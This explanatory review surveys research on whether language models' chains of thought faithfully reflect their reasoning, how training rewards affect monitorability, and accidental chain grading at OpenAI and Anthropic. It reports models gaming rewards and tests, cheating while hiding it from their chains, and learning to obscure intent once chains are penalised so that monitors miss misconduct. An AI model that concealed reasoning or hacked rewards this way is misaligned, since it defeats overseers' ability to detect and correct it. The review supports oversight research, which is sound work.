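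Researchers can also alter a step, for example by changing 24 to 27, and see whether the answer changes to 8. If it stays at 7, the model may have ignored the chain, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues cut and altered the chains of Claude models in 2023 and found that the models relied on their chains much more on some tasks than on others.

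A hint test changes the question instead. Researchers add a line such as "A Stanford professor guessed 8", keep the cases where this changes the model's answer, and count how many of those chains mention the hint's influence. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) justifies this narrow test by arguing that a model's real internal reasoning may be too complex to establish. With a planted hint, researchers know at least one thing that influenced the answer. But a chain that mentions the hint may still misrepresent the rest of the model's reasoning.

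Some papers also use "faithfulness" for looser properties, such as agreement between the chain and the answer. The same chain can pass one check and fail another:

| Check | Sound chain, but the model copied the 7 from a note | 4 × 6 = 27, which the model follows to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the question support every step? | Yes | No |
| Does the answer match the chain? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the chain mention the note? | No | There is no note |
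| Does altering the chain change the answer? | No | Yes |

Only the last two checks concern how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* states the requirements more formally, with $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the chain and $A$ for the answer:

- Sufficiency: $H(A \mid C)$ is low, so the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$, so the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the chain is known.
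- Necessity: changing $C$ changes $A$.

A hint test checks whether the chain is complete, while cutting or altering the chain tests whether it is necessary for the answer. The sound desk chain with the copied answer is sufficient but not necessary.

### How often models mention a hint

The best-known hint experiment is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025). According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Outcome-based reinforcement learning modestly improved acknowledgement rates before they levelled off. When training led a model to use hints to earn reward it didn't deserve, the model mentioned this in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time.

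Later models vary widely in how often their chains acknowledge a hint that influenced the answer. Young planted six kinds of hint in 498 multiple-choice questions and tested 12 open-weight reasoning models. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

Such percentages are approximate because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Rates also vary with the type of hint. In a test on logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

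Finished models differ in many ways besides their reinforcement learning, so comparing them can't show what that training contributed. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* instead follows individual models through training. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model received a reward for each correct answer to arithmetic problems that came with hints, which were right 75% of the time. The model followed wrong hints more often as training went on, but its chains seldom mentioned them.

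Another experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary maths problems and added wrong hints only during testing. As training went on, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. Answer rewards can therefore make a model less likely to disclose an influence that was absent from its training.

The paper's remedy, "CoT Gradient", changes the parameter update instead of the reward. Only the positions in the chain contribute directly to the update, so the model has less opportunity to learn a shortcut from the question to the answer. The Qwen model still followed wrong hints about as often, but explicit mentions no longer declined and its accuracy without hints didn't fall. The hinted value also appeared in about 90% of the chains that followed a hint, but this is a weak standard because the value may appear only as the chain's conclusion.

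### Measuring how much the answer depends on the chain

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the effect of answer-only training without hints. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the chain at every token. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer $y$ after the question $q$ and the first $k$ tokens of the chain $t$, and let $T$ be the length of the full chain. Then

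$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big), \qquad p_k = p_\phi(y \mid q, t_{1:k})$$

where $\phi$ is the model. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose researchers cut the sound desk chain only at the end of each line, and the model's probability of answering 7 is 0 after the first line, 0.5 after the second and 1 after the third. The three divergences are 1, 0.31 and 0, so CIR is about 0.44. If the model is certain of 7 from the start, CIR is 0.

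The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), asks whether another model can get the answer from the chain alone. Yu and colleagues delete any explicit statement of the answer and give the rest of the chain to a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without:

$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[a_{\text{with}} = a_{\text{without}}\big]$$

Here $a_{\text{with}}$ and $a_{\text{without}}$ are the verifier's two answers, and the score is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A chain ending in "21 ÷ 3 =" should score 1, because the verifier can finish the division without seeing the question. "Find the number of desks, subtract the lost ones and divide" should score 0. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is lenient, since a chain can score 1 without containing every necessary step. The steps don't have to be correct either, so the flawed desk solution would also score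 1.

### Forty tasks with answer rewards

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles and exercises. They used GRPO and rewarded only the answers. Accuracy improved, but causal importance (CIR) fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, so cutting the chain hardly affected the answer.

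Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Changes in accuracy correlated with changes in sufficiency (0.57) but not significantly with changes in causal importance (0.17).

On a task that required several operations on a matrix, the chains shrank to vague plans while accuracy rose. Sometimes the chain almost disappeared. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

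To test whether the models needed their chains, Yu and colleagues trained a second set to answer directly, keeping all settings the same except the instructions. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models that wrote chains finished about 5 points less accurate than those that didn't. On the other tasks, they finished 18 points more accurate.

This control suggests that much of the unfaithfulness arose because the model had learned to solve the task without a chain, and nothing in the reward required it to use one. A monitor still can't rely on such a chain, but the unfaithfulness doesn't have to mean that the model is hiding anything.

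Results were better on the most difficult level of MATH, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. These increases in CIR and SR came with a 45-point gain in accuracy, so the 50-point mark on the puzzles isn't a general threshold. The result probably depends on whether the model needs to reason in writing to earn the reward.

Tasks with high CIR or SR before training tended to keep it. Yu and colleagues therefore chose eight tasks where both measures were near zero after training, and fine-tuned the model on a few worked examples before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these examples as if teaching a student. The fine-tuning used the reasoning in these examples without the final answers.

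| Worked examples | CIR after reinforcement learning | SR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of examples. The examples taught the model both how to solve the tasks and how to lay out its reasoning, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Still, only two examples were enough to stop the chains from collapsing.

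### Why other experiments disagree

Answer-only training has a better record in Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with GRPO on maths, code, science, instruction-following and mixtures of these. They measured monitorability mainly by planting hints and having a monitor, a separate model, read the chains. The score is

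$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases it should flag and clears 75% of the others scores 0.6. One that flags everything scores 0, because its specificity is zero.

In the first 300 steps, this score rose by up to 0.17 with instruction-following data, 0.15 with all the data mixed, 0.11 with maths and 0.06 with science. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 (maths) and +0.09 (the full mixture). This matches the early gain and plateau that Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported. The figures overstate the early gain a little because they use the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, whose score may partly reflect luck.

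The gains weren't universal. Training Qwen3-4B on science, for example, made its chains less monitorable on code. More capable models weren't consistently easier to monitor. The highest scores came from training on the other subjects first and then on instruction-following, although that schedule lasted 1,200 steps instead of 800.

The results are less encouraging for models that answer questions about images. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, report that reinforcement learning raised accuracy while answers increasingly disagreed with the chains before them. They also found that the written reasoning usually made little difference to accuracy in five published reasoning models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Replacing it with an uninformative sentence changed accuracy by less than two points in 21 of 25 comparisons.

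When Zhao and colleagues started the chain with a false statement about the image, the models often gave the right answer even though the chain supported a wrong one. Ignoring a planted falsehood is sensible, but anyone reading the chain would predict the wrong answer. The models that best resisted misleading text also contradicted their chains most often, even on unaltered questions.

| Study | Models before training | Tasks | What the researchers measured | Effect of answer-only training |
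|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Instruction-tuned, not trained to reason at length | 40 tasks, trained separately | Whether cutting the chain changes the answer, and whether a verifier can recover it | Mixed, with many declines |
| Xiong and colleagues | Already fine-tuned on long chains | Maths, code, science, instructions | Whether a monitor can detect a hint's influence | Early gain, then little change |
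| Zhao and colleagues | Vision-language models | Questions about images | Whether the answer agrees with the chain | Decline as accuracy rose |
| *Faithfulness as Information Flow* | Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 | Arithmetic, code repair, maths | Whether the chain mentions a hint or shortcut | Low or falling rate of mention |

The starting models probably explain part of the disagreement. The models that Xiong and colleagues used had learned to write long chains before reinforcement learning began, and the worked-example experiment suggests this helps a great deal. The data also matter, because a model trained on one narrow puzzle can learn a shortcut that would be useless on a varied mixture of tasks.

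But the measures also capture different things. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability rose as the answer and the chain attended more to the prompt, and tended to fall as the answer attended more to the chain. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but this pattern suggests that a chain can report a hint more clearly without having more effect on the answer.

Xiong and colleagues swapped the conclusion at the end of a chain and checked whether the answer changed to match. Qwen3-4B checkpoints with better monitorability scores generally did better on this test. The link was less consistent for the DeepSeek model, especially on general-knowledge questions.

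Harder training problems do not always produce more faithful chains. On the DeepSeek model, Xiong and colleagues measured average monitorability of 0.39 after training on easy maths problems, 0.36 after a mixed set and 0.21 after hard ones. They suggest that the model solved too few hard problems to learn consistent habits. Training problems may need to be hard enough to require a chain but easy enough for the model to solve fairly often.

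### Rewarding steps that the evidence supports

Two methods from 2026, both called FaithRL, reward faithfulness directly. Both count a step as faithful if the supplied documents support it, which is close to validity. Neither tests whether the model used the step to reach its answer.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, train models on questions that require facts from several documents. For some questions a necessary document is missing, and the model should say it doesn't know. A verifier gives each step a mark $V$, which is 1 if the step relies only on the required evidence and 0 if it doesn't. The training then multiplies the usual GRPO term for that step by

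$$M = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)V + \alpha & \text{if the solution's advantage is positive} \\ (1-\alpha)(1-V) + \alpha & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary GRPO. With $\alpha = 0$, the setting that worked best, training rewards only the supported steps in a good solution and penalizes only the unsupported steps in a bad one.

The answer reward also discourages guessing. If the untrained model is right on a share $x_0$ of questions and gives a wrong answer on a share $y_0$, a right answer earns $y_0$, a wrong one costs $x_0$, and refusing an answerable question earns nothing. On such a question, answering therefore pays only if the chance of being right exceeds

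$$\frac{x_0}{x_0+y_0}$$

An untrained Qwen2.5-7B was right on 59.2% of questions in one dataset and wrong on 16.3%, which gives a threshold of about 78%.

During training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, whereas ordinary GRPO did not meaningfully improve it. Across three tests, the Qwen model was about as accurate as it was with GRPO (82.4% versus 82.8%) but gave about half as many wrong answers (7.3% versus 14.4%). Much of that reduction came from the answer reward, which lowered the rate to 8.8% without any step-level weighting.

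In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) apply their version of FaithRL to small models that answer questions about a given passage. A process reward model (PRM) checks each sentence of the chain against the passage. If the final answer is right, supported sentences get +1 and unsupported ones get −1, before any penalties for repetition. If the answer is wrong, the whole chain gets −1.

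The method also cuts a chain at its first unsupported sentence and has the model write a new continuation from that point. The two versions share the same beginning, so any difference in reward must come from what follows. Without this comparison, the share of answers that the passage supported fell from 79.8% to 67.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

Like other step rewards, this one invites padding. Nie and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when several sentences closely resemble the same earlier one.

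Before training, the passage supported 67.4% of the DeepSeek model's answers on a set of news questions, but only 6% of its chains contained no unsupported sentences. Answer-only GRPO improved support for the answers but made the chains worse. With FaithRL, the share of unsupported sentences in chains with right answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. A model other than the PRM graded these sentences, so the improvement isn't simply the result of learning to satisfy the PRM.

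Nie and colleagues also show that unsupported steps can reflect misunderstandings. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions about such steps, and the DeepSeek model failed 59% of the time, even though it had answered the original questions correctly. They used the hardest of five candidate questions for each test, so the failure rate on typical questions would be lower. The result doesn't show whether the model had used the faulty steps to reach its original answers.

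### Rewarding use of the chain

Yu and colleagues come closer to rewarding causal use. They add either of their measures to the answer reward $r_{\text{out}}$:

$$r = r_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{out}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

To save computation, the researchers cut the chain at only ten points when calculating CIR for the reward. Each bonus generally raised both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same as with answer rewards alone. Sufficiency still improved when the researchers removed restatements of the question from the chain, so the model wasn't just copying the question for the verifier. The bonuses didn't reliably help on tasks where the model had almost no initial success, because they contain no information about how to solve the task. They also don't measure whether the steps are true, so the flawed desk solution could earn the answer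 reward and both bonuses.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward the chain for being informative about the output. They sample $n$ chains for a question, each followed by an output, and calculate $p_{ik}$, the probability of output $i$ after chain $k$. The reward for chain $i$ is an estimate of the mutual information between chain and output:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\ln\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+\dots+p_{in})/n}$$

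where $L_i$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are two chains, and an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the logarithm is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability is 0.9 after both, the logarithm is 0, because the choice of chain made no difference.

Swapping chains in this way resembles a test of whether the model uses its chain to produce the answer. But the reward is also zero when several sound chains all lead to the same output, so a low value on an easy question does not prove that the model ignored its chain.

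A model could also raise this reward by hiding information in the chain that only it can read. Anwar and colleagues discourage such private codes by penalizing changes in how outputs follow from a given chain. They also focus training on the least informative chains. Unlike a reward for desirable-looking thoughts, the method uses no monitor that the model could learn to satisfy.

They first tried it on models whose chains had become misleading. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that passed visible programming tests by cheating and wrote chains that concealed it. Training cut cheating from 86.3% of solutions to 26.6% and raised the share of correct programs from 11.2% to 48.6%. A monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4% before training, with few extra false alarms. Simply rewarding length until the chains were about as long as those from this training raised the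 catch rate to only 3.9%.

Most of the gain in correct programs came from the model writing more chains of the kind that had already led it to correct code. A model can thus become easier to monitor partly because it does fewer things that its chain of thought could conceal.

Anwar and colleagues tested the chains' causal influence by cutting them short. That influence had risen both in this experiment and in one where a customer-support model had learned to deny product defects. Agreement between chain and output also improved in both. Removing copies of the answer from the chains hardly affected monitorability, so copying doesn't explain the gains.

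The results were different on three tests with harmful requests. Monitors became better at predicting from part of a chain whether the response would be safe. On one test, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. But the chain's measured causal influence on the response didn't increase. Instead, the model less often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then didn't comply.

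## Rewarding or penalising what the chain says

Rewarding reasoning steps requires a grader that reads the chain of thought. People also read the chain to catch a model cheating or planning something harmful, and they learn less from it if training has taught the model what a good chain looks like. Step rewards may therefore make the written reasoning sounder while making it harder to tell what the model is doing.

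Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call monitoring a model's chain of thought promising but possibly fragile, and ask developers of the most advanced models to consider how their decisions affect it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating could teach it to hide its intent and still cheat, and they advised against strong pressure on the chains of the most advanced models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers not to train chains to "look nice", all else being equal. The Forum wants developers to train the chain only to improve outputs and actions. It also declines to recommend publishing chains, because publication would give developers a reason to tidy them up.

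This advice doesn't rule out step rewards, which are usually meant to improve answers. The Frontier Model Forum names process supervision as a possible exception and says future research may support using it even if it makes chains harder to monitor.

### When the two rewards conflict

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, offer a way to predict which chain rewards do damage. They split the total reward into a part that depends only on the output and a part that depends only on the text of the chain. The output reward favours whatever computation produces a good output. The chain reward favours certain words. The two can relate in three ways:

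- They are aligned if writing a high-scoring chain makes the model do computations that also improve its output.
- They are orthogonal if some chain can score well and still describe accurately the computation that the output needs. A reward for writing in capital letters is an example, because a model can announce a cheat in capitals.
- They are in conflict if no high-scoring chain can describe that computation accurately.

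Only conflict should make a chain less monitorable.

On the desk problem, a reward for correct arithmetic is aligned with a reward for answering 7. A model that writes 4 × 6 = 24 instead of 4 × 6 = 25 scores better on arithmetic and is also more likely to reach 7. If the answer key wrongly lists 8, correct arithmetic no longer helps the model match the key. The two rewards are then orthogonal, because the model can still work out 7 in its chain and then note that the key probably lists 8. If the grader also penalises every line that isn't part of a sound derivation, that note lowers the model's reward and the two rewards conflict. The same arithmetic grader can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on which answer the output reward favours.

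A penalty for admitting a shortcut is riskier. Suppose a file gives away the answers to a set of problems. A right answer earns 1, and a chain that mentions the file loses 0.5. The average reward then depends on how often the model can solve the problems itself:

| What the model does | Easy problems (solves 95% unaided) | Hard problems (solves 5% unaided) |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer | 0.95 | 0.05 |
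| Copies the answer and mentions the file | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copies the answer without mentioning the file | 1 | 1 |

On the easy problems, honest work earns nearly as much reward as silent copying, so there is little incentive to copy silently. On the hard ones, only copying earns a reward, and the penalty means that silent copying earns twice as much as open copying. Without the penalty, both kinds of copying would earn 1.

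Kaufmann and colleagues tested their predictions in two settings, where models either put backdoors into code or tracked a series of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted, and stayed high when they were aligned or orthogonal. One of the conflicting rewards was a length penalty, so a reward on the chain can reduce monitorability even if it is unrelated to misbehaviour. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to learn, which may be why some earlier experiments that put pressure on the chain found no damage.

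The framework is harder to apply outside a toy task, because a developer has to know which computations the output reward favours, and nobody may have noticed the shortcuts that matter most. It also assumes that chains are transparent before training starts, which the hint tests give plenty of reason to doubt.

The effect of step rewards depends largely on what the grader responds to. A grader that scored only the truth of each step would usually be aligned with an answer check. Actual process reward models also respond to style, and many treat a false start as an error. If a model tries 25 desks, notices the mistake and corrects it, a grader that marks down the first attempt rewards the model for leaving it out, even if the attempt helped.

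### A small training run at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses an existing small run that had trained on the chain and was not part of any production model. At the start of the run, 11.2% of reward hacks (solutions that earned reward without doing the task as intended) went unmentioned in the chain, and by the end this had risen to 36.4%. Over the same period, solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% rarer.

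If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. By this rough estimate, most of the change came from additional hacks that the chain didn't mention. Someone counting only the mentioned hacks would have concluded that the model was improving slightly.

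In a comparable run after Google hid the chain, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes the result much more persuasive, because the decline could otherwise have come from continued training alone. Google treats the comparison as evidence that the direct pressure caused the decline. But this is a single comparison between small runs, and it covers mentions of hacking, so it doesn't settle whether the pressure also made hacking itself more common.

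### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally let graders see chains of thought while training models they later released. OpenAI found its cases by building a system to detect such errors and running it over past training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft of OpenAI's findings, reports in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the affected models include GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI had used the faulty grader on 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts.

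OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done substantial harm. Access to the chain had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability score unaffected, but didn't repeat that of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, the researchers deliberately put pressure on chains, and the properties they measured didn't change. All but one of these experiments put pressure on more samples than the error had in any affected model.

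Redwood Research mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. It still has doubts about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. OpenAI showed that graders with and without access to the chain agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it and had slightly different prompts. If those two disagreed on 3% of attempts, an extra 1% of disagreement from seeing the chain could easily go unnoticed. Redwood guesses that the run used ten trillion tokens, in which case 1% of the affected 1.5% would still be 1.5 billion tokens.

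A model might also stop mentioning something rare but important without any change in its overall score. For example, it might have mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader might have penalised only those. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed something like this. If it did, the chain would probably still reveal a harmful action that took some planning, but developers would have lost an early sign that the model had bad goals.

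Anthropic's errors reached more of the training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three incidents:

- A technical error exposed chains to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.
- An earlier error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.
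- Graders saw the chains of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

Redwood Research says the 8% error significantly reduces confidence that the model's chains reveal an intent to misbehave, but its main complaint is about procedure. It estimates that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the error. If 8% of inputs contain a chain, the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one is $1-0.92^{100}$, or more than 99.9%. For the smaller error, the chance is only about 1%. In such cases, Redwood suggests altering the chain, leaving the rest of the attempt alone and checking whether the reward changes.

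In Anthropic's defence, Redwood notes that the company's risk report didn't rely much on being able to monitor chains, so preventing this error wasn't a priority. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt also doubts that the accidents matter most. He guesses that Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mainly because of ordinary training on outputs. If a model doesn't distinguish strongly between its chain and its output, training on one may also change the other.

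### Pressure on the output can reach the chain

In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, Drori and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this effect, which they call feedback spillover, in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one task, the model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector, and it lost reward each time it used the word "detector" in its output. The training did not penalise the word in the chain, but in some runs the model stopped using it there too.

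A second task, closer to real misconduct, used a puzzle that was impossible to solve honestly. The model could succeed only by reading or changing the program that checked its answer. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost vanished from the chain, and the model succeeded as often as before. They then replaced the phrase penalty with a judge model, which was given only the output's explanation and penalised any admission of reading the program. The chains also became less explicit about reading it. The model's success rate averaged 82.6%, compared with 93.8% without the penalty. In a run four times as long, the chains became even less explicit and the success rate was 87%.

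Part of the explanation lies in how policy gradient methods assign credit. Write $r_{\text{task}}$ for the task reward and $r_{\text{pen}}$ for the penalty on the output, and let $g_{\text{chain}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ be the parameter changes that would make the chain and the output more likely. The update is then

$$(r_{\text{task}}+r_{\text{pen}})\,(g_{\text{chain}}+g_{\text{out}})$$

The penalty multiplies the chain's part of the update even though only the output earned it. If success is worth 1 and the penalty is −0.5, a chain that leads to a penalised output gets half the weight of one that leads to a clean output. Frank chains tend to precede frank outputs, so training makes them less common. Drori and colleagues suggest dropping the offending term:

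$$r_{\text{task}}\,g_{\text{chain}}+(r_{\text{task}}+r_{\text{pen}})\,g_{\text{out}}$$

This wouldn't stop spillover completely, because the same parameters produce both the chain and the output, so a change to one can carry over to the other. Using separate models for the two would address that. Drori and colleagues tried a simple version on the detector task, and it sometimes kept the word in the chain, but the results varied a lot between runs. Separate models would also need up to twice the computation.

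These are early results from artificial tasks. A model can satisfy a penalty on one word by using it less everywhere, so the judge experiment is more informative. The puzzle forced the model to cheat every time, and a larger model might separate its chain from its output more sharply. Still, the result matters for developers who never grade the chain, since nearly all of them train outputs to look acceptable.

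### Rewards that don't match the instructions

A chain can also be uninformative because the reward favours something the prompt doesn't ask for. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models of 20 to 120 billion parameters on tasks with deliberately wrong rewards, and trained a control model for each on the correct reward. Nobody graded the chains, so the framework of Kaufmann and colleagues would not predict this problem.

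A monitor then read the chains and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task or something else. The table shows averages across the three models. Monitorability is again sensitivity times specificity, here for how well the monitor distinguishes the wrongly rewarded models from the control models. The last column shows monitorability after a remedy that Yan and Hewitt propose.

| Instruction | What the wrong reward favoured | Outputs that hacked the reward | Monitorability | Monitorability with the remedy |
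|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Score two equally good responses | Preferring Gemini's response to Claude's | 98% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Write a correct program | Passing some tests and failing others | 62% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The control models hacked the reward 5% of the time on average. The monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that hacked the reward. On the first task, the chain typically discussed how to stay within the length limit, but the output could run to three times that limit. In some coding runs the chain shrank to a phrase such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only when the chain contained a clue, such as a draft of the faulty program.

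Monitorability can be low even when the prompt doesn't contradict the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, average monitorability on that task fell from 0.32 to 0.23, although one of the three models improved. They think the models mainly reason about what the prompt contains, while training shapes the output separately. If they are right, the chain is unhelpful even though nothing pressures the model to conceal anything.

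Their remedy is to describe in the prompt what the reward favours. A language model compares high- and low-scoring outputs from the first training run and proposes descriptions. The researchers keep the one that most increases an untrained model's reward. They then train again from the beginning, adding the description to the prompt for half of the sampled solutions but updating the model as if the prompt didn't contain it. The model learns to state the aim in its chain when the prompt doesn't include the description. This method doesn't require anyone to know in advance what is wrong with the reward.

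The share of hacks that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%. Hacks fell only from 87% to 79% of outputs, and most of that drop came from one model on one task. False alarms also increased for some correctly trained models, especially on the scoring task. The description may be as useful as the retraining, because a developer who reads that the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini" can correct the reward.

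### Shorter chains and borrowed ones

Developers also penalise long chains to save computation. Anwar and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model for 200 steps with such a penalty and had a judge model rate from 0 to 4 how complete and legible its chains were. The average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on graduate-level science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME problems. These losses are small, and the rating doesn't measure how well a monitor catches misconduct. Their reward for informative chains recovered 56% of the loss on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

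In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI examines two abilities that could weaken monitoring. One is solving problems without writing a chain, which improves with better pretraining and some changes to a model's architecture. The other is controlling what the chain says, which reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase. Redwood Research had already raised a similar concern about training on earlier models' outputs, because a new model could inherit uninformative chains from an old one whose training nobody can now fully check.

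Neither ability shows that a model conceals anything. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of controlling its chain than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test didn't exist. But OpenAI expects chains to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, and its own safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) depend partly on monitoring.

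## Whether trained models still need instructions to reason

In 2022, users who wanted a chain of thought usually had to ask for one. Reasoning models now write one by default, but people still give them four kinds of instruction about reasoning:

- to reason step by step
- to put the chain and the answer in a certain format
- to apply certain rules, such as a safety policy
- to write the reasoning itself in a certain way, for example in French or without a particular word

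### Asking for steps

Before reasoning models existed, Kojima, Gu and colleagues measured how much it helped to ask a model to reason, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They added "Let's think step by step" after each question and let the model write a chain of thought. Then they gave the model the question and chain again, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", so that a program could pick out the answer. Most of their experiments used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

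| Test | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Coin flips (is the coin still heads up?) | 12.8% | 91.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The coin-flip result overstates the benefit of a chain of thought. When Kojima and colleagues prompted for the answer with the plainer phrase "The answer is", the model scored 53.8% without a chain of thought and 87.8% with one. The choice of phrase hardly mattered on GSM8K.

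The fall on CommonsenseQA fits a broader pattern. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) combined results from over 100 papers with their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, and found that prompting for a chain of thought gave large gains mainly in maths and logic.

Asking a model to think step by step seems to help much less if the model has been trained to reason. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School reported in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025) that the request improved such models' accuracy marginally at best and made their responses take significantly longer. This is probably because these models write a chain of thought anyway.

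Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave seven reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, problems from six maths tests. Five of the models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that DeepSeek had fine-tuned smaller models on R1's solutions. Each model saw the question alone, the question with "Let's think step by step", and the question after five worked examples. Adding the instruction or the examples raised accuracy in 61 of 84 comparisons with the question alone. The table shows some of the results.

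| Distilled model | Test | Question alone | Request for steps | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 5.7% | 32.8% | 31.3% |
| 8B | AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 3.3% | 23.3% |
| 32B | GSM8K | 82.7% | 92.0% | 83.2% |
| 32B | MATH | 42.3% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| 32B | AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 43.3% |

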